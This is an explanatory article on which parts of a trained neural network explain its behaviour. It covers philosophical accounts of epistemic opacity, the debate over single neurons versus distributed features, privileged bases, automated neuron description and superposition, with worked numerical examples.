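# Epistemically relevant elements: which parts of a neural network explain what it does, and why single neurons often do not

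## What an epistemically relevant element is

An epistemically relevant element (ERE) is a part, state or pattern of a system that someone must know to explain the behaviour they are asking about. The phrase comes from the philosophy of computer simulation, and philosophers now also apply it to artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's image classifiers and chatbots. A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through very many simple calculations. Programmers choose the network's overall layout, but an automatic training procedure sets the numbers that the calculations use, and nobody decides what any one of those numbers is for.

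Explaining what a trained network does requires citing some of its parts, and researchers disagree about which. Some cite single neurons, the small calculating units that make up the network. Others prefer features, which are usually spread over many neurons, or circuits, groups of connected units that carry out a task together.

The choice of elements has practical consequences. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) discusses CLIP, an image model trained to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this problem. A method that marks the influential parts of a picture would have correctly highlighted the label, but it would not have explained why the model relied on the label over the fruit.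 Researchers found neurons in the network that respond both to images and to written text, and knowing about these neurons made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

### Readable numbers, unexplained behaviour

A developer can inspect every number in a trained network. Kästner and Crook note that developers also have the architecture, the learning algorithm, the objective and the training data, and can run any experiment on the network and observe all of its effects. Neuroscientists have nothing like this for a brain. Yet Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, observes that the people with access to the parameter values are often the first to ask for further explanation, whether to show that a system does what it should or to improve it when it does not. AI3SD's *Interpreting opacity*, a recorded talk on neural networks, starts from the puzzle that we know everything that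 goes on inside these systems, yet their own designers still call them opaque. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) separates opacity about a network's predictions from opacity about how it learned to make them, and points out that designers with full access to the learning process may still not understand it.

The puzzle is older than deep learning. The physicist Steven Weinberg imagined a computer that could follow every molecule in a glass of water. He wrote that it would produce only a mountain of computer tape, and you would still have to find the turbulence or the temperature in it.

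### Humphreys's definition

The philosopher Paul Humphreys quotes that remark in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), the paper that gave the field its standard definition of opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t exactly when X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements" of it. The process is *essentially* opaque to X when X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. Papers still start from this definition, including *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), which examines whether astrophysicists should worry about using opaque methods.

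Opacity in this sense depends on the person and the time, so the same program can be opaque to its user and clear to its author, or opaque today and clear next year. Because the definition requires knowing "all" of the epistemically relevant elements, a single unknown element makes a process opaque. Humphreys mentions that partial opacity could also be defined, but leaves the definition to the reader.

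The definition does not specify which elements are relevant. According to a footnote, this depends on the kind of process, and an example from mathematics suggests that it also depends on the person. One reader of a proof may consider a step essential to the justification, while another finds it trivial enough to drop.

*Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) raises three objections related to this gap. First, "knowing" an element could mean knowing that it exists, what its inputs and outputs are, what function it has, or whether its result is correct. Second, if relevance depends on what the agent wants to find out, then an agent who wants to find out nothing has no relevant elements to be ignorant of, so almost nothing is opaque to that agent. Third, the size of the elements creates a dilemma. If we divide a simulation into a few large steps, each seems relevant, but a scientist can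 easily know something about each of them. If we divide it into single additions, there are too many to know, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant.

Beisbart is writing about simulations such as climate models, but the dilemma applies to neural networks with little change. If we treat the whole network as one step from picture to label, we learn only what went in and what came out, which the user already knows. If we treat each multiplication as a step, nobody would cite any particular one to explain why the network labelled an apple as a phone. The way out is to look for elements that nobody specified in advance and that are larger than a multiplication but smaller than the network. Whether a trained network contains such elements is an empirical question.

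Beisbart's complaint about "know" also shows that the opening puzzle has two possible solutions. Developers may know the wrong elements, because they have the weights but not the larger patterns. Or they may have the right elements but know only their values, not what they do. Much of the dispute over neurons is about which solution is correct.

### Relevant to explaining, or to trusting?

Humphreys wrote of humans being unable to "examine and justify" every element of a computation, and some later authors have focused on justification alone. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) defines the relevant factors as those that bear on justifying claims based on a process. In *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*, Kubyshkina and Petrolo name three elements, the input, the procedure and the output. In their face recognition example, a user may not know which images the developers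 trained the network on, may not know what its hidden layers do, or may be sure that two photographs show the same person when the network classifies them as different people. The algorithm is opaque to a user who lacks a justification for any one of the three elements.

This is a reasonable account of when to rely on a program, but it doesn't help us choose between neurons and circuits, because both belong to the "procedure". A belief based on a computer model can also be justified even if the person holding it doesn't know how the model works inside. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, describe a position called computational reliabilism, which holds that such a belief can be justified by the model's reliability, as indicated by evidence that may include testing, past record and expert knowledge.

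Two other readings, the ones that matter for choosing units, tie relevance to explanation. For Zednik, an element is something like a step in turning inputs into outputs, or a momentary change of state. It is epistemically relevant if it is "not only known to the agent" but something the agent can cite to explain another element or the system's overall output. Zednik deliberately leaves "explain" loosely defined. Physical structures, mathematical states and even reasons can all qualify, and different people will need different ones.

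Taken literally, Zednik's wording implies that no system is ever opaque to anyone, which defeats the definition it is meant to complete. Humphreys counts a system as opaque to someone if at least one of its relevant elements is unknown to that person. But Zednik's wording makes an element relevant to someone only if that person knows it, so no relevant element can be unknown.

Zednik's condition is best made hypothetical, so that an element is relevant to an agent if the agent *could* cite it in an explanation after coming to know it. Zednik cannot have meant that the agent must already know the element. A footnote on essential opacity mentions relevant elements that an agent does not know and even cannot know, and Zednik advises anyone facing an opaque system to seek knowledge of the appropriate elements, which would be pointless if they already had it. Under the hypothetical condition,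 CLIP's text-and-image neurons were relevant before anyone had found them. Relevance still depends on the agent, which matters to Zednik. A bank customer who learned the value of one weight in a loan-assessment program could do nothing with it, so the weight is not an ERE for that customer.

Kästner and Crook avoid the problem by leaving knowledge out of the definition of an element. They define elements as "robust patterns which underlie or maintain a system's behaviour" and are "relevant to the epistemic goals of an agent". The agent's knowledge matters only for the later question of whether the system is opaque to that agent. A pattern is any non-random arrangement within a system, a notion they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Their account of robustness draws on the philosopher William Wimsatt.

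Zednik starts from steps and states, whereas Kästner and Crook start from patterns, which can take in thousands of numbers at once and cross the boundaries that the programmers drew. Zednik also allows explanations in terms of things outside the machine, such as an applicant's income, while Kästner and Crook look for patterns inside it. Their definition also sets two tests that don't depend on the agent, so finding a pattern interesting is not enough. The pattern must be robust, and it must underlie or maintain the behaviour.

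Beisbart's indifferent agent is still something of a problem, because an agent with no epistemic goals has no EREs on this account either. The definition at the head of this section removes most of the problem by tying relevance to a question. People can choose whether to ask why CLIP called the apple a phone, but once somebody asks, what would answer the question does not depend on how much they care.

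The choice of elements also affects how opaque a system looks. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) suggests that a model looks opaque when too many of its elements are relevant or unknown for anyone to follow the computation in a reasonable time. But that number depends on how the model is divided into elements. Kästner and Crook's main example is a group of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detects curves. The group involves about 50,000 weights, too many to understand one by one, but the researchers who studied it reported that they could describe the algorithm in a few English sentences.

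Even a good division of a network into elements may leave something unexplained. Humphreys later called deep networks "representationally" opaque. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), the worry is that some of a network's internal representations match no familiar concept, and perhaps never will. One might then isolate the right pattern but have no word for what it represents. Philosophers have not agreed on an analysis of opacity, and new ones still appear, including Raleigh and Knoks's *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks* (2025).

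### The parts of a network

The basic part is the *neuron*, which in this context means one number that the network computes and the small calculation that yields it. Suppose a neuron receives three inputs: 0.5, 2.0 and 1.0. Each input has a *weight*, a number fixed in training that sets how much the input counts and in which direction. Let the weights be 1.2, −0.4 and 0.9, and let there be a constant of 0.1, called the bias. The neuron multiplies and adds:

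(0.5 × 1.2) + (2.0 × −0.4) + (1.0 × 0.9) + 0.1 = 0.8

The neuron then passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common one leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero, so the result, called the neuron's *activation*, is 0.8. If the second input rises from 2.0 to 5.0, the sum falls to −0.4 and the activation is 0. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of such calculations would be equivalent to one weighted sum, which would severely limit what the network could do.

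A *layer* is a set of neurons at the same stage of the calculation, and its activations are the inputs to the next layer. According to Buijsman and Durán, a typical network has millions of weights and the largest have trillions.

Image networks often use *filters*, small grids of weights that the network applies at every position of the picture. For example, a 3-by-3 filter might have −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. On a patch of even brightness, the two sides cancel and the weighted sum is 0. On a patch that is dark (0) on the left and in the middle and bright (1) on the right, the sum is 3, so the filter detects a vertical edge. Sliding the filter one pixel at a time over a 6-by-6 picture gives 16 positions, and Kästner and Crook explain that one can think of each position as a separate neuron, in which case all 16 neurons share the same nine weights. "The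 edge detector" can therefore mean the filter or one of its neurons, and authors do not always say which.

*Activation space* represents a whole layer at once, with one axis for each neuron. A layer of two neurons with activations 0.8 and 0.3 is at the point (0.8, 0.3) on a plane, and a layer of 512 neurons is at a point in a space of 512 dimensions. Each input puts the layer at some point in its space. A *direction* in this space specifies how much weight to give each neuron. The distance of the point (0.8, 0.3) along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.72. A single neuron is also a direction, since (1, 0) gives the activation of the first neuron alone. Researchers who argue about neurons and features are often arguing about which directions deserve attention, and whether the ones along the axes are special.

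Chatbots use a design called the *transformer*. It splits text into words or pieces of words and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each. Two alternating kinds of block update these vectors. An *attention* block moves information between positions in the text. For each word, it scores the words it may draw on, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes in information from those words in those proportions. It usually runs several copies of this process in parallel, called *attention heads*. An *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It computes a layer of neurons from the vector, much like the neuron in the example above, and adds a weighted combination of their activations back to the vector. When researchers refer to "neurons" in a language model, they usually mean those in the MLP blocks.

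Researchers can test whether a part of a network matters for the output by removing it, which is called *ablation*. They set the part to zero, or to its average value over many inputs, and see how the output changes. Suppose an output equals twice the first neuron minus the second. With activations of 0.8 and 0.3, the output is 1.3. Setting the first neuron to zero lowers the output to −0.3, a change of 1.6. Setting it to its average, say 0.5, gives 0.7, a change of 0.6. The first change measures how much the output depends on the neuron being active at all, and the second measures how much it depends on the neuron being more active than usual. Ablation gives direct evidence about whether a pattern underlies a behaviour, which researchers cannot tell just from seeing what the pattern responds to.

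The table lists the candidate units. The CLIP and InceptionV1 examples come from Kästner and Crook. The layer and feature examples come from a study of a small language model by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, as described in Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024). "XAI" is short for explainable AI.

| Unit | What it consists of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | One number that multiplies one input | The −0.4 in the neuron worked through above |
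| Neuron | A weighted sum passed through a nonlinear function | A neuron in CLIP that responds both to images and to written text |
| Filter | A small grid of weights shared by many neurons | The 3-by-3 filter for vertical edges |
| Layer | All the neurons at one stage | The 512 MLP neurons of the small language model |
| Attention head | One of the parallel copies in an attention block | A head that draws almost entirely on the preceding word |
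| Feature | Commonly, a direction in activation space | A direction that is active on DNA sequences |
| Circuit | Units and the connections between them | The curve-detection circuit in InceptionV1, which spans five early layers |

### Do neurons qualify?

Rabiza adopts Kästner and Crook's definition and asks which parts of a network meet it. Rabiza writes that neurons "often fall short as effective units for human interpretation", and that individual units "viewed in isolation fail to clearly demonstrate how their functions contribute" to the behaviour of the whole network. Researchers therefore look for other components.

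The text supports the claim that single neurons often explain little when studied alone, but not the stronger claim that they are never good units of explanation. The first sentence includes the word "often". The second lacks that hedge, which makes the stronger reading possible, but it applies only to neurons "in isolation". The paper's abstract lists neurons first among the functionally relevant components that an explanation might identify, alongside layers, circuits and activation patterns. Rabiza's example from image recognition also depends on neurons, because researchers worked out the curve circuit by sorting individual neurons into families and tracing the connections between them. Kästner and Crook write that the relevant components are not *limited* to units such as neurons, which does not rule neurons out, and the explanation in their CLIP example relies on neurons.

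Rabiza has evidence for the weaker claim. In the Anthropic study, researchers broke the 512-neuron layer into more than 4,000 features, and a human evaluator who did not know which was which found the features considerably easier to interpret than the neurons. Rabiza also quotes the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who doubted that a map of a network's components would help when the components are as "tiny, simple, and numerous" as neurons. Both the study and Creel's doubt concern what people can understand. A neuron might be hard for a person to label and still contribute heavily to an output.

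What a part contributes to a system depends on what the rest of the system does with it, so no part shows its contribution "in isolation". This is as true of a direction in activation space as of a neuron, which makes it a weaker argument against neurons than it may seem. If features or circuits are better units than neurons, the reason must still hold when researchers study all three in place, with their connections.

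## The view that single neurons and filters are usable units

Researchers who explain networks through neurons hold that neurons are not an arbitrary way of dividing up a network, and that people can find out what many of them respond to and do. Their view does not require every neuron to stand for one thing. Neuroscientists were already arguing over a similar position about brains half a century ago.

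In 1972 Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" for the psychology of perception. *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* quotes his suggestion that perceptions come from "a rather small number of neurons selected from a very large population" of mostly silent cells. The evidence came from cells that responded selectively to a key pattern, or "trigger feature", even when other conditions changed. Edwards (2016), in *Distinguishing Representations as Origin and Representations as Input*, states the doctrine as a causal claim that explanations referring to groups of cells or whole brain regions can always be broken down into interactions between individual neurons.

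The "grandmother cell" is a more extreme idea, a neuron that responds only to one complex thing, such as your grandmother. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the name to a joke Jerome Lettvin told in a 1969 lecture, about a surgeon who removes the brain cells that encode a patient's mother. Nobody settled whether such a cell should respond to one particular grandmother or to any grandmother. Researchers recording from epilepsy patients later found a neuron that responded to different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. But according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, it did not respond when Aniston stood next to Brad Pitt and did respond to a picture of her co-star Lisa Kudrow alone. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, counts Barlow among those who later claimed that grandmother cells exist,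 and Quian Quiroga, who worked on the Aniston recordings, among those who vigorously disagree.

Barlow's 1972 doctrine does not depend on that dispute, because a few neurons can underlie a perception even if none of them is exclusive to it. The same is true of units in artificial networks.

### Why the neuron axes are special

Many different sets of axes can describe a point in activation space, so an advocate of neurons has to say why the neuron axes are better than others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) answers with the idea of a *privileged basis*, a set of axes that the architecture singles out.

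Take a layer of two neurons that has no nonlinear function. On some input its weighted sums are 0.8 and 0.3, and the next layer computes twice the first minus the second, which gives 1.3. Now rotate the axes. The first number becomes 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.72, and the second becomes −0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = −0.46. Rotating the next layer's weights in the same way turns (2, −1) into (0.4, −2.2), and the output is

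(0.4 × 0.72) + (−2.2 × −0.46) = 1.3

The two networks' outputs also match for every other input, so the networks behave identically even though their neurons measure different things. Their behaviour gives no reason to prefer one pair of axes over the other, so there is little point in asking what the first neuron means.

The outputs differ once each neuron replaces its sum with zero when that sum is negative. The original sums are both positive, so the original output is still 1.3. In the rotated network, −0.46 becomes 0 and the output drops to 0.288. Changing the next layer's weights cannot fix this, as a second input shows. Its original sums are 1.2 and 0, which give an output of 2.4. After the rotation its sums are 0.72 and −0.96, so the layer passes on 0.72 and 0, exactly as it did for the first input. The rotated network must therefore give both inputs the same output, while the original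 gives 1.3 and 2.4.

*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) points out that one can always reorder the neurons without changing what the network computes, by undoing the reordering in the next weights, but this only renumbers the same axes. Many current language models compute each MLP neuron by multiplying two weighted sums, one of which has first gone through a nonlinear function. The multiplication also works neuron by neuron, so the argument covers these models.

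It does not cover the *residual stream*, the running vector that a transformer keeps for each word and that its blocks add to. In theory the coordinates of that vector are arbitrary, but Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that in practice they are not. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its adjustments separately for each parameter.

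A privileged basis favors features that line up with single neurons, but features may still not line up, for instance if the network has more features than neurons. How closely they align in real networks has to be tested by experiment. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) used an image classifier that was 92% accurate on a standard set of small pictures. Randomly rotating its early layers raised the error about as much as leaving those layers untrained, so the classifier's accuracy depended on the particular axes.

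It is less clear whether separately trained networks settle on the *same* axes. That paper found that they do not, whereas *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found agreement above chance. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 627 sentences, matching each unit of one model to the most correlated unit of another. The average correlation between matched units was 0.27, and it fell to 0.25 when they randomly rotated one model's axes. The drop is small, but it appeared in all 12 pairs of models. The original axes also scored well below the best possible rotation, so they are better than random axes but probably not the best ones.

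Neurons devoted to a single concept are rarer still. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) looked for them in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, using hospital records and treating diagnostic codes as the concepts. The highest selectivity score was 0.73, on a scale where a neuron associated with only one of the concepts would score 1, and Knauer and Rodner concluded that they had found no grandmother cells. A follow-up, *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), found that less than 1% of neurons were significantly tied to a specific concept. Both studies examined the output vectors of whole layers, where the privileged-basis argument gives the least reason to expect concepts to line up with single neurons, so they provide little evidence about the neurons inside MLP blocks.

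### Why filters are natural units

In image networks, the filter is often a more sensible unit than the neuron. The neurons that share a filter differ only in which part of the image they respond to, so one explanation covers all of them. Researchers call the map of activations that a filter produces a *channel*. In papers on circuits in image networks, "neuron" usually means a channel, as with the curve-detecting "neurons" of InceptionV1.

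Deeper in a network, a filter takes input from all the channels of the layer below. A 3-by-3 filter applied to 64 channels therefore has 9 × 64 = 576 weights, but it still produces a single map. The nonlinear function usually acts on each number in the map separately, without mixing channels. The privileged-basis argument then applies to channels as it does to neurons.

Researchers began inspecting filters soon after deep image networks became successful. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recount how Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of the image classifier AlexNet in 2014. Early layers detected edges, and later ones responded to increasingly complex patterns.

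### Neurons with a recognisable job

According to Barez and colleagues, researchers who inspected text networks by hand in 2015 and 2016 also found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length.

The best-known case is the "sentiment neuron", which Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI described in 2017. They trained a recurrent network, which reads text step by step, to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The training used no sentiment labels, but one of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. On a standard set of film reviews, a threshold on this unit sorted positive from negative with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. When the researchers fixed the unit at a high or low value during text generation, the network produced favourable or unfavourable reviews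 respectively.

David Bau and colleagues wanted a measurement that didn't rely on a researcher's judgment. Their 2017 method, *network dissection*, used pictures in which people had labelled the areas showing each of 1,197 visual concepts. For each channel, they marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared them with the labelled areas. The score, which Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) explain in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, is the overlap between the marked and labelled areas divided by the total area they cover together. If 100 pixels are marked for a channel, a lamp covers 150, and 50 of these overlap, the score is 50 / 200 = 0.25.

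Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its overlap score with a concept was above 0.04. This is lenient, since two areas of 100 pixels each would pass with only 8 pixels in common. More persuasively, they found that single units matched far fewer distinct concepts after they randomly rotated a layer's axes, which preserves all of the layer's information. The original axes were therefore better places to look for human concepts than random ones.

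An overlap score shows that a unit responds to something, but Zednik requires more of a feature detector. It must be *sensitive*, responding reliably when the feature is present; *relatively unique*, meaning that no other intermediate part of the network is similarly sensitive; and *causally efficacious*, meaning that it significantly influences the output. The sentiment neuron does well on sensitivity and influence, but its accuracy does not show that it is relatively unique, because other units could carry the same information.

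Zednik's example is a 2018 study in which Bau and colleagues examined networks that generate photorealistic pictures, including pictures of churches and their surroundings. They looked for units whose activity corresponded to recognisable things such as trees. By switching those units on or off, they could make trees appear or disappear without spoiling the rest of the picture. They could also repair flaws by switching off the units behind unwanted patches of texture. Zednik notes that "feature-generators" would be a more accurate name for these units, since the network was making pictures, not recognising them. The study is good evidence that people can control what a network does through its neuron axes, but weaker evidence that they can do so through single neurons, because some of the interventions acted on clusters of units.

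### Automatic neuron description

Language models have too many neurons for people to inspect by hand, so in 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the roughly 307,000 MLP neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the procedure. GPT-4 received five 64-token excerpts on which a neuron was highly active (a token is a word or piece of a word), along with the neuron's activations as whole numbers from 0 to 10. It then wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. A *simulator*, a language model that was given the description but not the activations, predicted the activation for each token of a text on the same scale. The description's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

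Suppose a neuron's description is "words about weather" and the text is "the rain fell today". The simulator predicts activations of 0, 10, 2 and 0 for the four words, and the true values are 0, 8, 4 and 0. The correlation is about 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. Bills and colleagues found more than 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. Most descriptions scored poorly.

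How well a description appears to fit a neuron depends on the score used. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active on pictures of pets and silent on other animals. If we check only the pictures that activate it, "animal" fits as well as "pet". If we check only whether pictures matching the description activate it, "dog" fits as well as "pet". They tested 18 scores for bias towards descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. Only five passed, including correlation and the overlap score from network dissection. However, correlation failed when they calculated it on a sample that over-represents strong activations, as Bills and colleagues had done.

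In 2024 Dami Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trained smaller models to describe and simulate neurons. Their system generated several candidate descriptions for each neuron and kept the one with the best score. They published descriptions of every MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, nearly 459,000 in all.

Later work keeps the simulation test but changes how the descriptions are produced. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), the explaining model receives the internal vector itself as part of its input. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several cooperating agents to describe *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, and scores the descriptions on held-out text. *LINE* (2026) applies the test to image networks, using a simulator that predicts from the description how strongly each image will activate the neuron.

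*ADAG* (2026) departs furthest from the original method. It produces one description of the text that activates a neuron and another of the continuations that the neuron promotes or suppresses, based on contributions scored from −10 to 10. The second description is useful because a neuron's inputs may not show what it contributes to the output.

### No extra training and no remainder

Neurons also have the practical advantage of already being in the network. The main alternative is to train a second network, such as a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), which rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), training this second network takes computing power, and using this approach to follow a model through its own training takes even more. The paper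 also reports that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of SAE features.

The SAE's reconstruction is also inexact. If a neuron's true activation is 0.8 and the SAE reconstructs it as 0.7, the missing 0.1 may still affect the model's output, but no direction in the dictionary accounts for it. Using the neurons themselves avoids this error, because an MLP block adds a weighted sum of its neurons' activations to the running vector, plus at most a constant.

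Single weights, like single neurons, can be read from the network exactly and without extra work, but nobody proposes to explain a chatbot weight by weight. These advantages therefore count in favour of neurons only where people can also work out what the neurons do.

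## The view that features spread over many neurons are the units

Many neurons have no short description because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives two examples. One neuron in a small language model is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (which browsers send to fetch web pages) and Korean text. One neuron in an image model responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Its activity doesn't show whether the picture contains a cat or a car, so the neuron alone cannot explain why the model answered "cat". The earliest mention of the problem in machine learning reported in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) is from 2016, when Nguyen and colleagues found that some neurons stood for a single idea and others for "strange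 mixtures of ideas".

One concept can also involve several neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Wes Gurnee and colleagues tried to predict properties of a text from as few neurons as possible. In the early layers of language models, single neurons distinguished a compound term from other word pairs that shared one of its words, but they also responded to unrelated phrases. For one compound term, the summed activations of three neurons separated it almost perfectly from every other combination in the data. Single neurons looked more promising as units in the middle layers, where one detected French text. Removing a French neuron raised the prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

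Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart described this pattern in 1986 under the name *distributed representation*, in which many units together represent each thing and each unit helps to represent many things. Barez and colleagues credit Hinton with showing in the same year that networks can learn such representations. The neurons in Hinton's network encoded interpretable properties of the concepts, so a distributed representation can still have meaningful neurons. Paul Smolensky went further in 1988 and argued that concepts correspond to patterns over many units and that a single unit stands for something finer than a concept. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites some support from brains. Researchers could still work out what a task involved from recordings of the prefrontal cortex after excluding every neuron that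 was selective by itself.

Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on which features we assume. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) gives the example of a network that sorts points on a plane into four quadrants. If the relevant features are the signs of x and y, a neuron that responds to x alone has one meaning and a neuron that responds to x + y mixes two. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the second neuron has one meaning and the first is the mixture. Calling the cat-and-car neuron a mixture therefore assumes that "cat" and "car" are among the relevant features. This assumption is hard to doubt for cats and cars, but less obvious for properties without everyday names.

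### Features as directions

If concepts are spread over neurons, researchers need some way to find them. The *linear representation hypothesis* proposes that each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. A layer's activation vector h is then roughly a sum of directions w, each multiplied by a number f that measures how strongly its concept is present:

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, the lists of numbers that language programs use for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives something close to "queen", as if there were a direction for gender. Elhage and colleagues add a theoretical reason for networks to store concepts as directions. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum, so it can detect any direction in one step, whereas reading a concept stored in a more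 complicated way would take several layers.

Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all concepts are best represented by directions, from a weak version, on which only some are. They find good support for the weak version and many counterexamples to the strong one. Both versions are compatible with treating neurons as the units, since a neuron's axis is itself a direction. An argument against neurons must also claim that most of the important directions are not neuron axes.

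This view also needs an account of what a feature is, which has proved difficult to give. Elhage and colleagues reject the idea that any function of the input counts, because "cat plus car" would then be as good a feature as "cat". They also reject limiting features to concepts that people understand, because a network that predicts protein shapes might discover a chemical structure nobody has noticed. They provisionally define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admit that this is slightly circular. The definition still relies on neurons, since a real network's features are the properties that neurons in a larger, imagined network would represent.

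### Three features in two dimensions

One possible reason a network does not give each feature its own neuron is that it has too few neurons. A layer of 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can store more features than that by letting their directions overlap, which is called *superposition*. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that features cannot each have their own neuron when they outnumber the neurons, so some neurons must be polysemantic.

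Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in a toy model small enough to understand completely. The input x is a list of made-up features, each of which is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector, h = Wx, and then tries to recover it:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the weight matrix W is the direction of one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ gives how far h lies along each direction. The vector b is a list of biases, and *ReLU* replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

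The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions. We can place their directions 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The inner product of any two is −1/2, so each feature, when present, lowers the reading for the other two by half its own strength. With the biases at zero, the network recovers the following:

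| Features present at strength 1 | Position h | Readings before the ReLU | Recovered features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Features 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

When only one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly, because the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. When two are active, the network recovers each at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out and leave the same position as an empty input, so no readout could tell those two cases apart.

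Neither coordinate of h can identify a feature by itself. The first coordinate is −0.5 when only feature 2 or only feature 3 is present. It is 0.5 when only feature 1 is present, at half strength, and when features 1 and 2 are both present in full. The second coordinate is 0 when only feature 1 is present and when no feature is. Anyone who inspected the coordinates one at a time would call both polysemantic, but together they identify any feature that occurs alone.

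This arrangement pays only if features rarely occur together. Suppose each feature is present, at strength 1, with probability p, independently of the others. The alternative to sharing is to give two features an axis each and drop the third, guessing its average value p every time. The expected squared error is then p(1 − p). Sharing costs nothing when one feature is present, 0.5 when two are, and 3 when all three are, so its expected error is

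0.5 × 3p²(1 − p) + 3p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

At p = 0.01, sharing gives an expected squared error of about 0.00015, and dropping a feature gives 0.0099, around 65 times as much. At p = 0.5, the error is 0.56 for sharing and 0.25 for dropping. The two are equal at p = 1/3. The ReLU is essential, because without it a single active feature would produce an error of −0.5 on each of the other two. For rare features, the expected squared error from sharing would then be about 1.5p, which is worse than dropping one.

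Elhage and colleagues saw the same behavior in networks they trained to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

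The number of directions that are *almost* at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a layer can represent many features with little interference between any two. The tighter limit is on how many features are present at once. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 result by Garg and colleagues that applies when the readout is a single linear map. In that case, apart from smaller factors, doubling the number of features present at once roughly quadruples the width the layer needs, whereas squaring the total number of features only doubles it.

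### What the toy model leaves open

The toy model's hidden layer is linear, because the ReLU acts only on the output. The coordinates of h are therefore not a privileged basis, and are more like a transformer's residual stream than the neurons in its MLP blocks. The basic model shows that a narrow layer can carry more features than it has dimensions, but not whether features would avoid the neuron axes in a layer where those axes matter. Elhage and colleagues also trained small networks to compute with features in superposition, for example by taking their absolute values, and found that both single-meaning and polysemantic neurons could form. They wrote that it was very unclear what would generalise to real networks.

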